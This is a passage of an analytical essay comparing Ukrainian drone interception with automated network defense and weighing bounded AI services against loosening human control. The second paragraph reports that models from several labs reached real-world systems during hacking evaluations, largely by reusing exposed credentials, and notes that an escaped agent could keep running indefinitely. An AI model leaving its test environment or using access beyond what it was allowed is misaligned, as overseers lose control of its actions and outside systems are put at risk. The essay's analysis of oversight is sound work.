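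### Where the comparison breaks down

Software can keep running and people can copy it easily, whereas an interceptor drone can't copy itself and its battery usually runs out in less than an hour. Attackers turned ARTEX, a tool for testing defenses, to their own use. ThreatRoundup reports that ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, yet about 90% of the 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels in one count first appeared after that date. Some belonged to legitimate researchers, so the count doesn't measure attacks, but it shows how hard software is to recall.

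Limits on where software may act can fail as well. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These evaluations tested hacking ability, so they are only indirect evidence about defensive agents. Still, an agent that leaves its test environment may be able to keep operating indefinitely, while a drone that crosses its geofence soon has to land.

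Targets are also harder to define in a network. A Shahed has a recognizable shape and speed, while an intruder may use the same account and programs as the person whose password was stolen. But reconnecting a computer is easy compared with replacing a helicopter and its crew, so network defenders can reasonably automate some actions that would be reckless in the air.

### Two readings of the case

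On one reading, the case supports bounded services. Ukraine faced the largest drone attacks of any country and responded with separate systems for detection, flight and terminal guidance. People still chose or approved targets on its main interceptors. Network defenders are similarly being advised to fix known weaknesses, collect better logs, and automate a short list of containment steps.

This reading assumes that cues will keep up with the attackers, which requires that Russia not destroy too many radars and that intruders not become much quieter. It also assumes that governments will keep their limits when an opponent doesn't, even though Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous attack drone. Finally, it assumes that a few seconds of human approval counts as real control, which Branwen's chess example gives some reason to doubt.

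On the other reading, the bounds are already loosening. Interceptors cover a far larger area than guns and stay active for longer, and at least one manufacturer has automated the second attack. In network defense, the FBI now recommends acting first and reviewing afterwards. People gave up each of these limits for a practical reason, and they could give up human control of target selection for similar reasons.

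That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that loosening one limit leads to loosening the next, but so far Ukraine has kept its requirement for human verification even as interceptors have gained a wider range. The second is that removing the last human decision would help as much as removing the pilot did, but for the MaXon interceptor, doing so would save only about ten seconds per target. The conclusion is more convincing for networks, where waiting for a person's approval can account for nearly all of the delay.

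How companies respond to quieter attacks would help show which reading is right. If they mainly improved their logs and tightened permissions, that would support Drexler's view. If they let searching agents shut down systems across the whole network without review, that would support Branwen's, especially if the companies that did so suffered fewer break-ins than the rest.
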